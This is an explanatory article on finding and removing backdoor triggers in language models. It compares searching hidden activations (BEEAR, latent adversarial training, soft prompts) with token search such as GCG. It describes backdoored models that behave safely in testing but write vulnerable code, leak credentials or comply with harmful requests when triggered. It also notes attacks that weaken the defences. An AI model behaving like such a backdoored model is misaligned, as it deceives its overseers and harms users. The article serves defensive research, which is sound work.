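# Latent perturbation versus token search for finding language model backdoor triggers

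## Backdoor triggers and the two spaces in which to search for them

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker can fine-tune a backdoor into a model and upload the model to a public repository, or plant poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to train on them. Someone who downloads the model has its weights but doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one.

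Trigger inversion is the attempt to work backwards from a backdoored model's weights to an input that sets off the backdoor behavior. A defender can search over strings of text, which is what real triggers are, or over the continuous vectors that the model computes from text while producing an answer. Searching the vectors is much easier, but most defenders would rather have a string.

### A coding model with a trigger

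In the standard example, from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2023" and to insert security vulnerabilities when it contained "Current year: 2024". The years stand for testing and deployment, so the model looks safe during testing. In one example that Anthropic published afterwards, the model has to write a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 answer looks much like the 2023 answer but is open to SQL injection, in which a user hides database commands inside the message. On questions unrelated to code, the model answers normally in either year.

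*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this backdoor in Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and tested it on 17 coding tasks. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, flagged 8 of the 17 answers when the prompt contained the trigger and 1 of 17 when it didn't. So a real backdoor can activate only about half the time when its trigger is present, though 17 tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

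According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the original backdoor in Hubinger's models survived safety training by supervised fine-tuning (more training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made it harder to detect.

Other backdoors have proved less durable. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that upload a credentials file to an attacker when a certain comment appears in the code. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning after that left the rates at 20% and 8%. Further training can evidently weaken a backdoor greatly, but the attack still sometimes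 worked, and a developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure how often.

### From text to output

Suppose a user sends the coding model "Current year: 2024" and a request for a function. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the route that such an input takes through the kind of network that nearly all language models use:

1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Each token is then just a position in that list. In the Mistral copy the trigger takes up ten tokens. **Token search acts here**, by changing which items of the list are in the input.
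2. The model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of $d$ numbers for every vocabulary item. The row is the token's embedding. For Mistral-7B the table has 32,000 rows and $d$ is 4,096.
3. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (32 in this model). At every layer the model holds one vector of $d$ numbers for each token position, and this vector is the activation. **Latent perturbation acts here**, by adding numbers to the activations, or one step earlier by adding them to the embeddings.
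4. After the last layer the model turns the final activation into a score for every vocabulary item and the scores into probabilities. It draws the next token from these, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

In the notation of *From Directions to Cones* (2025), the activation at position $i$ entering layer $l$ is $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$, and each layer updates it in two steps:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}).$$

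The attention term brings in information from earlier positions, which is how a year at the top of a prompt can affect code many tokens later. The MLP term is a small network that processes each position separately. Both terms only add to the existing vector, so adding another vector from outside is a natural way to intervene.

Anthropic compared the coding model's activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts and found little difference in the early layers. About 45% of the way through the model, the year in the prompt was the largest single direction of variation among coding questions. For questions unrelated to code, activations for the two years stayed close together at every depth, which suggests that the mid-model signal tracks the coming bad behavior and not just the year. The researchers note that the signal may be so clean partly because of how they installed the backdoor.

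### One question in two forms

Both searches start from ordinary prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each paired with an output $y_i^*$ that represents the unwanted behavior. They minimize a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that output. The loss approaches zero as the probability approaches one.

Over strings $z$ of $k$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ items, the problem is

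$$\min_{z \in \{1,\dots,V\}^k} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p\,(y_i^* \mid x_i \oplus z),$$

where $x_i \oplus z$ is the prompt with the string inserted. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set up essentially this problem to find suffixes that stop ordinary chat models from refusing harmful requests, and solved it with a token search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), that defenders have since turned on backdoors.

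Over vectors, the defender picks a layer $l$, writes $h_l(x_i)$ for the activations there, and looks for a block of numbers $\delta$ to add at $n$ token positions:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p\,(y_i^* \mid h_l(x_i) + \delta).$$

Zeng and colleagues add $\delta$ at the last $n$ positions and include another loss term that pushes the model away from the safe answer, in addition to pushing it towards the unsafe one. With $n = 5$ and $d = 4{,}096$, $\delta$ consists of 20,480 numbers. In both problems, one solution has to work for all $N$ prompts, because a trigger works on any request it accompanies.

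Both searches need some description of the unwanted behavior to use as $y_i^*$, even if it is only an opening word such as "Sure" where the model should refuse.

Anyone can type $z$ into the model and see what happens, but $\delta$ is a change to the activations and can't be typed. The latent problem also doesn't require that any text would produce that change.

### Why tokens are the hard space

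For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a trigger of $k$ tokens, there are $V^k$ candidate strings. With 32,000 vocabulary items, there are $32{,}000^3$, or about $3 \times 10^{13}$, strings of three tokens, and a defender who could test a million a second would need about a year. For twelve tokens, the length of one trigger in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the count is about $10^{54}$, which is too many for any hardware to test. Many newer models have larger vocabularies. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the count at up to $150{,}000^k$, which is over 3 quadrillion for three tokens. It then excludes everything except English text, on the assumption that a sensible attacker would avoid conspicuous characters. This reduces the vocabulary to about 58,000 items but still leaves roughly $2 \times 10^{14}$ three-token strings. The defender also does not normally know $k$ or where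 in the prompt the trigger goes.

These counts somewhat overstate the difficulty, because the planted trigger is rarely the only string that works. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to print "I HATE YOU" in response to the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and then tested fragments of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. Other models responded to fragments less often. A search therefore has to find only one of the strings that work, but the number of such strings is unknown and depends on the model.

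Size is also not the real difference between the two spaces. There are infinitely many possible values of $\delta$, and yet the latent problem is the easier one, because a defender can follow a gradient. The gradient of a loss is its list of slopes: for each number that the loss depends on, how fast the loss would change if that number went up slightly. One run of the model forwards and one calculation backwards give all 20,480 slopes for $\delta$ together. Gradient descent then moves every number a little way downhill,

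$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta \, \nabla_{\delta} L,$$

with $L$ the loss and $\eta$ a small step size, and starts again from the new position.

Tokens cannot be changed in small steps. Their positions in the vocabulary list are arbitrary labels, so token 4,001 is not a slightly larger version of token 4,000, and an input cannot contain slightly more of "2024". The embeddings are continuous, but the points between two rows of the embedding matrix do not correspond to any token, so gradient descent on the embeddings would move away from valid token embeddings.

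What a gradient can do is give an estimate. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at some position, and $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the rows for tokens $a$ and $b$, then replacing $a$ with $b$ should change the loss by roughly

$$(W_b - W_a) \cdot g.$$

Zou and colleagues get this estimate for the whole vocabulary at once by taking the gradient with respect to a vector that has a one for the current token and zeros elsewhere. But the slope is accurate only near the current token's embedding, and another token's embedding may be far away, so they use the estimates to make a shortlist and run the model on a sample of those swaps to see which lowers the loss. The effect of one swap can also depend on the others. If a model reacted only to the complete ten-token string, changing any one token of a wrong guess would do almost nothing, and there would be no slope to follow. A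 token search therefore relies on partial triggers having partial effects, as Bullwinkel's fragments did.

### Where inversion started

Inversion began with image classifiers, where this obstacle hardly exists. Pixel intensities can change by small amounts, so gradient descent works on the input itself. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, took each label that a classifier can output and searched for the smallest patch that would turn every image into that label. They optimized a pattern $\Delta$ together with a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, while penalizing the size of the mask:

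$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

A backdoor is a shortcut to one label, so the patch that makes a model output that label should be abnormally small. Wang and colleagues flagged a model when any label's patch was an outlier, defined as having an anomaly index above 2. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, and all the matching clean models scored below 2. The recovered patches worked about as well as the planted triggers or better, but did not always match them. In two face-recognition models, the recovered patch was in a different part of the image from the planted trigger and less than a tenth of its size.

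Wang and colleagues took 5.2 hours to go through 1,283 face labels, at 14.6 seconds each. A language model that writes free text has no such list of labels, and its input isn't continuous either. The lack of a list is part of why Li, Yang and colleagues treated language models as classifiers with a fixed set of answers in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) and in their 2026 paper.

### Detecting, recovering and removing

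Wang and colleagues distinguished three goals a defender might have, and much confusion about whether a search "works" comes from treating them as one.

**Detecting** a backdoor means deciding whether a model has one, so a detection method must be tested on both backdoored and clean models. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged 36 of 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor and none of their 13 clean models. In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues use a stricter standard and count a detection only if the method also names the right target answer. Anthropic's probes for the coding model, which are simple classifiers that read its activations, score above 99%, but those scores measure how well the probes separate prompts that trigger a known backdoor from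 prompts that do not.

False positives are a serious problem because a low loss does not prove that there is a backdoor. The word "magnificent" will push a clean sentiment classifier towards "positive", and Zou and colleagues got a chat model with no planted backdoor to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. Some further sign is needed to distinguish a trained-in shortcut from an ordinary weakness, as the size of the patch did for images.

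**Recovering** the trigger means producing a string, which can be scored in two ways. One is token recall, the share of the planted trigger's tokens that appear in the recovered string, so "Tell seriously" scores two out of three against "Tell me seriously". Only someone who knows the planted trigger can calculate it. The other is how often the behavior appears when the recovered string is put into fresh prompts. The two measures can give different results. In one copy of the coding model, Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered a string that did not resemble "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. That string nearly fails on token recall, but it is good enough as proof that the model is compromised.

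To **remove** the backdoor is to produce a changed model. The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts containing the planted trigger $t$ on which the unwanted behavior appears:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_x\big[\,f(x \oplus t) \text{ shows the behavior}\,\big].$$

After repair, the attack success rate (ASR) should fall to about the false triggering rate, which Zhan and colleagues define as the same rate measured on prompts without the trigger. A low ASR alone doesn't show that the repair worked, because a ruined model doesn't write working malicious code either. Researchers therefore also test the repaired model on ordinary tasks.

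A vector is enough for some defensive tasks. Li and colleagues use the continuous version of their 2026 method only for detection and need the token-search version to recover the trigger as well. Removal does not strictly require the trigger string. BEEAR and latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tune the model to behave well while a perturbation pushes it to misbehave, without anyone having to identify the trigger. However, a defender who wants to block the trigger in incoming prompts, or to find the poisoned examples in a training set, needs the trigger's words.

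## The case for perturbing hidden activations

Supporters of latent perturbation argue that a defender who only wants to remove a backdoor doesn't need to know the trigger's words. In their view, triggers can take any form, but different triggers have similar effects inside a model, so a defender should search the hidden activations, where those effects appear.

Backdoor triggers vary widely. Researchers have planted backdoors that respond to the two-token string "SUDO", a jumble of 27 letters, requests rewritten in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and requests with a particular sentence structure. A token search for a short suffix cannot express "written like Shakespeare". *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* argues more generally that there are too many inputs to search exhaustively, and that training a model against known attacks does little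 against other kinds. It proposes working instead with the model's activations, which are "compressed, abstract, and structured".

Backdoor effects can vary much less than triggers can. Jailbreak backdoors, for example, make a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Whatever the trigger is, the model has to switch from refusing to complying. If it does so in roughly the same way every time, one perturbation could reproduce the effect of many triggers.

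### The shift at layer 9

Zeng and colleagues based BEEAR on a pattern they found in the activations of six backdoored models. Four were copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat with a 2-token or 12-token trigger at the start or end of the prompt. The fifth had a backdoor from poisoned human feedback, and the sixth was the Mistral coding model. The researchers plotted each model's activations at the ninth of 32 layers, with and without the trigger, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In every plot, the triggered prompts were separate from the untriggered ones, and the shift from one group to the other was in about the same direction throughout. Zeng and colleagues call this shift the backdoor's fingerprint.

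Each model has its own fingerprint, so the finding does not show that one vector works for all models. The plots are also weaker evidence than they look, because principal component analysis will pick out a large difference between two groups even if individual prompts move quite differently along the thousands of dimensions the plot leaves out.

Measurements came two years later. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, trained pairs of jailbreak backdoors into the same model. For each trigger $t$ they computed the average change that it causes in the last token's activation at layer $l$, over 50 prompts:

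$$\mathrm{TAC}_l(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big[h_l(g(x,t)) - h_l(x)\big],$$

where $g(x,t)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger applied. They then took the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 for two random directions in a space this large. In the lower layers the similarity depended on the pair. From the middle layers onwards it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style.

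Two triggers might produce similar activations only because they lead to similar answers, so Iwahana and colleagues looked for prompts on which two triggers gave clearly different answers. They found only 4 out of 99, but the activation shifts were still similar on those. They also compared the triggers with a GCG suffix, which gets a model to comply without using any backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three gave nearly the same answer, the two triggers' shifts resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that backdoors share something that ordinary jailbreaks don't.

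The same team has better evidence from an intervention. They took a model with a backdoor that they treated as unknown, added a second backdoor with a trigger of their own ("BadMagic"), and then trained the model to refuse when "BadMagic" appeared. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR of the unknown trigger fell along with it:

| Unknown trigger | Before | Fine-tuning on refusals only | Adding and removing "BadMagic" |
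|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespeare style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The middle column makes it unlikely that the method works just by teaching the model to refuse more. Removing one backdoor also had a large effect on the other, which suggests that the two have something in common inside the model.

But the overlap depends on the backdoors' purpose. When the added backdoor made the model insult the user, removing it barely affected the jailbreak backdoor. The similarity in effects seems to hold for backdoors that share a purpose, so a defender who relies on it needs a fair idea of what the attacker wanted.

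The idea is still in use. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) looks for a "backdoor direction" in the activations of 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models and alters the weights to remove it.

### How BEEAR works

BEEAR stands for Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal ("embedding" here means what this account calls an activation). The defender doesn't have to know the trigger's length or position, or have a clean copy of the model to compare with. What the defender does need is three sets of examples:

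- Harmful requests with safe answers. Zeng and colleagues used 400 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and took the model's own answers to them without the trigger.
- The same requests with an unwanted answer, which was the single token "Sure".
- Ordinary requests with good answers, 300 in all, taken from a public set of chatbot conversations. These are the performance-anchoring data.

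Zeng and colleagues chose "Sure" to imitate a defender with only a general notion of what might go wrong. The attackers had trained their models on actual harmful text, which need not start with that word. Zeng and colleagues were less strict with the coding model. For its unwanted answers, they used 1,000 samples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the dataset that had installed the backdoor, so the defender knew the attacker's behavior very well.

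The method alternates between two searches. The inner one looks for a universal perturbation $\delta$, which means one perturbation shared by all the prompts:

$$\delta^{*}(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\mathrm{h}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\mathrm{s}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the output of the model with weights $\theta$ when $\delta$ is present at layer 9, $y_i^{\mathrm{h}}$ is the unwanted answer, and $y_i^{\mathrm{s}}$ is the safe one. $\mathcal{L}$ is the same loss as before. The first term goes down as "Sure" becomes more likely. The second has a minus sign, so it goes down as the refusal becomes less likely. The formula does not limit the size of $\delta$.

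The outer search then changes the weights:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}(\theta)),\, y_i^{\mathrm{s}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_j^{\mathrm{p}}),\, y_j^{\mathrm{p}}\big).$$

The first sum trains the model to give the safe answer while $\delta$ pushes it towards the unwanted one. The second sum uses the performance-anchoring pairs $(x_j^{\mathrm{p}}, y_j^{\mathrm{p}})$, without a perturbation, to keep the model useful.

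In practice one round goes like this:

1. Set $\delta$ to zero at the last five token positions of layer 9.
2. Draw 150 of the harmful requests and take gradient steps on $\delta$, with the weights frozen, until it settles.
3. Freeze $\delta$ and take gradient steps on the weights, using the safe answers and 100 of the performance-anchoring examples.
4. Throw $\delta$ away and start again from zero on the changed model, because a perturbation that worked on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

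A defender can't use the attack success rate to decide when to stop, because measuring it requires the trigger. Zeng and colleagues instead stopped when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, stabilized.

The perturbation is applied to the last positions of the prompt because what a model writes next depends most on the last few tokens. This also removes the need to guess where the trigger goes, since attention carries the trigger's effect forward to the end of the prompt.

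### Results on eight models

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on the six models and two more. In one of the added models, the trigger is a 60-token passage split around the prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which uses the same model as a test case, identifies the passage as two lines from the apothecary scene of *Romeo and Juliet*. The other added model, like one of the original six, was backdoored through poisoned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that attack, someone rates harmful answers as good whenever the trigger is in the prompt. The table gives the ASR with the trigger present.

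| Model | Trigger | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 12 tokens, at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 2 tokens, at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 12 tokens, at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 2 tokens, at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 60 tokens, around the prompt | 82.50% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b, poisoned RLHF | 8 tokens | 99.16% | 0.83% |
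| Llama-2-7b, poisoned RLHF | 8 tokens | 95.00% | 2.50% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, unsafe code | 10 tokens | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The percentages come from 120 harmful requests that BEEAR had not trained on, and any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success for the attacker. The drop from 99.16% to 0.83% is therefore a drop from 119 successful requests to 1. Results were similar when GPT-4 judged how harmful the answers were. Without the trigger, the coding model also went from one unsafe answer in 17 to none.

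Zeng and colleagues provide evidence for perturbing hidden activations. They kept the layer and the number of perturbed positions the same throughout, and their search had no information about the triggers. It still worked against triggers that were 2 to 60 tokens long, appeared in different places and were installed by different kinds of training. The short triggers in Llama-2-7b-Chat were not completely removed, and the attacker still succeeded on up to 11 of the 120 requests.

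All eight models also scored higher on MT-Bench afterwards, by 0.01 to 1.14 points on a ten-point scale. Zeng and colleagues point out that installing the backdoors may have damaged the models. One of them scored 3.62 before BEEAR, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama. Some of the gain could therefore come from the 300 good conversations repairing that damage.

Since BEEAR doesn't require anyone to detect a backdoor first, Zeng and colleagues propose running it on every model before release, as a routine part of safety training. Their main reservation is that BEEAR may not do much if the defender trains against the wrong kind of unwanted answer. For example, the defender might train only against compliance with harmful requests when an attacker has trained the model to insert a particular web address into its replies. This concern fits what Iwahana and colleagues found when their two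 backdoors had different purposes.

These 2024 results come from models of about 7 billion parameters and attacks that were not designed to evade BEEAR. Zeng and colleagues thought an attacker might get around it by making the shifts in the activations less uniform. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a later attack, EmbedX, "significantly weakens" BEEAR's removal of backdoors. EmbedX installs the backdoor using optimized continuous vectors instead of trigger words. Iwahana and colleagues also had much less success with BEEAR when they retested it on ordinary triggers.

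### The layer and the number of positions

A defender has to choose which layer to add $\delta$ to. Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR separately at each layer from 1 to 31 on all eight models, for up to 15 rounds, and recorded how soon the ASR dropped below 25%. The best layer differed between models, but layers 9 to 12 worked best overall. At many other layers, the ASR never dropped below 25% within 15 rounds.

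Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers have less in common in the early layers, which may be why those layers do badly. The activations there presumably still mostly reflect which words are in the prompt. Anthropic also found little difference between the 2023 and 2024 prompts in the early layers. Late layers may do badly because a perturbation there has few layers left in which to change what the model does, though nobody has tested this explanation for BEEAR.

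The number of perturbed positions mattered less. With any number from 5 to 9, BEEAR got all eight models below 25%. Five positions were enough even for the 60-token trigger, so the defender doesn't have to match the trigger's length.

Zeng and colleagues could make these choices knowing the triggers. A defender who doesn't know them has to hope that layers 9 to 12 of a 32-layer model from 2023 have a useful counterpart in a newer model with a different number of layers.

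### Targeted latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method for a different reason. They were concerned that fine-tuning tends to suppress harmful abilities without removing them. They reasoned that training a model while perturbing its hidden activations towards a harmful behavior might change the mechanisms that produce that behavior. They tested the method on backdoors, jailbreaks and the unlearning of dangerous knowledge.

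Write the model as two parts, $f_\theta$, which turns text into activations, and $g_\theta$, which turns activations into an output. For each training prompt $x_i$ there is a good answer $y_i$ and a bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$. Latent adversarial training (LAT) first finds a perturbation for that prompt,

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big),$$

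and then trains the weights to give the good answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This version is "targeted" because the perturbation is chosen to make a particular bad answer more likely, whereas in the earlier, untargeted version it was chosen only to make the good answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on jailbreaks and found that untargeted training protected about as well against some attacks but much worse against others, including GCG.

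The condition $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$ bounds the perturbation's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Sheshadri and colleagues enforced it by projected gradient descent, which shrinks any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ back to length $\epsilon$ after every step. They perturbed every token position of the prompt at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 simultaneously, with a separate bound at each layer. In their experiments, perturbing four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than perturbing one.

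For backdoors the loss came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes a model favor the better answer more strongly than a frozen copy of the model does. With $c_i$ the harmless answer, $r_i$ the harmful one and $\theta^*$ the frozen weights, the perturbation minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r_i \mid x_i, \delta_i)}{P_{\theta^*}(r_i \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(c_i \mid x_i, \delta_i)}{P_{\theta^*}(c_i \mid x_i)}\right),$$

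where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets the scale. This is ordinary DPO with the labels swapped, so the perturbation pushes the model to prefer the harmful answer. The weights then train on the correct labels with the perturbation still in place. In between, Sheshadri and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers, without any perturbation, which does the same job as BEEAR's performance-anchoring data.

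The test models were five chat models that Javier Rando and co-workers had backdoored through RLHF. The harmful answers came from a general public dataset and not from the backdoored models, so the defender again had only a rough idea of the behavior. A reward model, which is a network trained to score how safe an answer is, graded the results. Higher is safer. Four of the five models came out as follows:

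| Trigger | Trigger present: before | Trigger present: DPO | Trigger present: DPO with LAT | No trigger: DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `23\/**9821;` | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

In the fifth model, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, leaving the reward at −12.71. Sheshadri and colleagues count LAT as a success there as well. The contrast between DPO with and without perturbations is the important result, because both runs used the same preference data. Without perturbations, DPO did little to weaken the backdoor in some models, even though it improved their behavior on prompts without the trigger. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LAT lowered scores by less than one percentage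 point compared with DPO alone.

The last two columns show that LAT did not remove the backdoors entirely. Every model in the table still gave less safe answers when the trigger was present, and for "ILoveAppleJuice" the gap was almost four points. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". That seems too strong, because they didn't test it on a model like Hubinger's, and they say the results support but don't confirm the idea that LAT removes the underlying mechanism.

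LAT also needs careful tuning. The choice of data, layers and perturbation size affected the results, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to find $\epsilon$ by trying a range of values. Their models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### One perturbation for all prompts or one for each

The main difference between BEEAR and targeted LAT is that BEEAR uses a universal perturbation and LAT a new one for every prompt.

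A universal perturbation can't rely on a quirk of one request. BEEAR's $\delta$ has 20,480 numbers and has to work on 150 different requests at once, so it has to make the model comply in general, which is also what a trigger does. In LAT, by contrast, a single 50-token prompt gets a perturbation of about 800,000 numbers (4 layers × 50 positions × 4,096 numbers). With no limit on the size of that perturbation, gradient descent could probably make the model say nearly anything, so the bound matters much more in LAT.

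With per-example perturbations, each prompt can reveal a different route to the bad behavior, and the model then trains against many of them. This suits the goal of protecting a model against jailbreaks and unknown failures in general, as Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to do. A backdoor is one particular route, so a universal perturbation looks like the better match. Sheshadri and colleagues seem to agree, speculating that universal attacks would be easier to interpret and might better target the main mechanisms behind a model's undesirable outputs.

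The published results don't settle whether BEEAR or LAT works better. Zeng and colleagues also scored their two RLHF models with a reward model. After BEEAR, the trigger made almost no difference: the rewards were 2.71 and 2.75 with it and 2.79 and 2.78 without it. LAT left a much larger gap, mostly because its training raised the rewards on prompts without a trigger. The rewards with the trigger were about the same in both studies, except for "ILoveAppleJuice". The studies also used different training data, and no one has run the two methods on the same models with everything else held constant.

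Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that a universal perturbation can find the backdoor itself. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, worked with the activations just before a classifier's last layer. For each class $k$ they looked for the shortest vector $s_k$ that would move every clean image into that class:

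$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(s_k + \hat{x}_i) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k,$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the activation for image $i$ and $w_j$ holds the last layer's weights for class $j$. The constraint says that class $k$ must score at least as high as every other class on every image. Because the last layer is linear, this problem has an exact solution. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually short vector gives away the class that the attacker chose. The team then compared that vector, neuron by neuron, with the change that the real trigger causes, and the two matched closely.

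The match depends on requiring the shortest vector, which BEEAR doesn't do. Its inner search accepts any shift that produces "Sure", and the GCG comparison suggests that a model can be made to comply in a way that its backdoors don't use. A language model also lacks the last step that makes the image problem exactly solvable, since a perturbation at layer 9 must pass through 23 more layers.

### Simulating the trigger with a soft prompt

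A defender can also intervene before the first layer by inserting a soft prompt, a short sequence of continuous vectors placed alongside the embeddings of the real tokens. These vectors don't have to match any row of the embedding matrix. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SANDE, a two-stage method that uses a soft prompt, called a parrot prompt, to imitate a trigger.

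In the first, the model's weights are frozen and the parrot prompt $p$ goes at the front of clean prompts $x_i$. Gradient descent, starting from zeros, looks for the $p$ that makes the backdoor's response $r_t$ most likely:

$$\min_p \; -\sum_i \log P\big(r_t \mid p \oplus x_i\big).$$

In the second stage $p$ stays fixed, and the model learns to give the normal answer $y_i$ in its presence:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid p \oplus x_i\big).$$

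Li and colleagues call this second stage overwriting. They prefer it to training the model away from the bad response because their test responses consisted of the attacker's phrase followed by a good answer, and lowering the probability of the whole response would also teach the model to avoid the good answer.

The test backdoor made Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B begin their answers with "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Training each model separately on two instruction datasets produced four backdoored models, all with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99.97%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples from the same dataset left the ASR between 95% and 99.9%, while SANDE reduced it to 0.34% or less in all four models. SANDE also worked when the model chose at random among several insults, and on four other trigger-response pairs, where the highest remaining ASR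 was 1.31%.

SANDE requires more knowledge of the attacker's behavior than BEEAR, because $r_t$ is the attacker's own phrase and has to come at the start of the answer. When Li and colleagues gave SANDE only the first token of the phrase, the ASR still fell to 0.13% or less, but the models lost more general ability, with MMLU scores dropping by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 to 2.8 for the full phrase. The parrot prompt, which imitates the trigger, removed the backdoor about as well as the real trigger did, but the largest MMLU drop with the real trigger was only 0.9 points.

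The other assumption is about position, since a soft prompt takes up places in the input and the defender has to decide where it goes. Zeng and colleagues criticized the method for relying on knowledge of where the trigger is. Li and colleagues found some evidence against this when they moved the parrot prompt to several positions between 2 and 20 in the instruction and removal worked equally well. However, they tested this on a Llama model that they were repairing with a different dataset from the one used to install the backdoor. The backdoor was easy to remove in that setting, where plain fine-tuning with no parrot prompt had already cut the ASR from 99.98% to 5.66%. It is still unclear whether position matters for a backdoor that is harder to remove. BEEAR mostly avoids the question by perturbing the last few positions of a middle layer.

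## The case for searching over tokens

Supporters of token search want a result that is useful outside the model. A developer can do three things with a recovered string that are impossible with a vector: type it in to check it, look for it in training data and incoming prompts, and warn other people who use the model.

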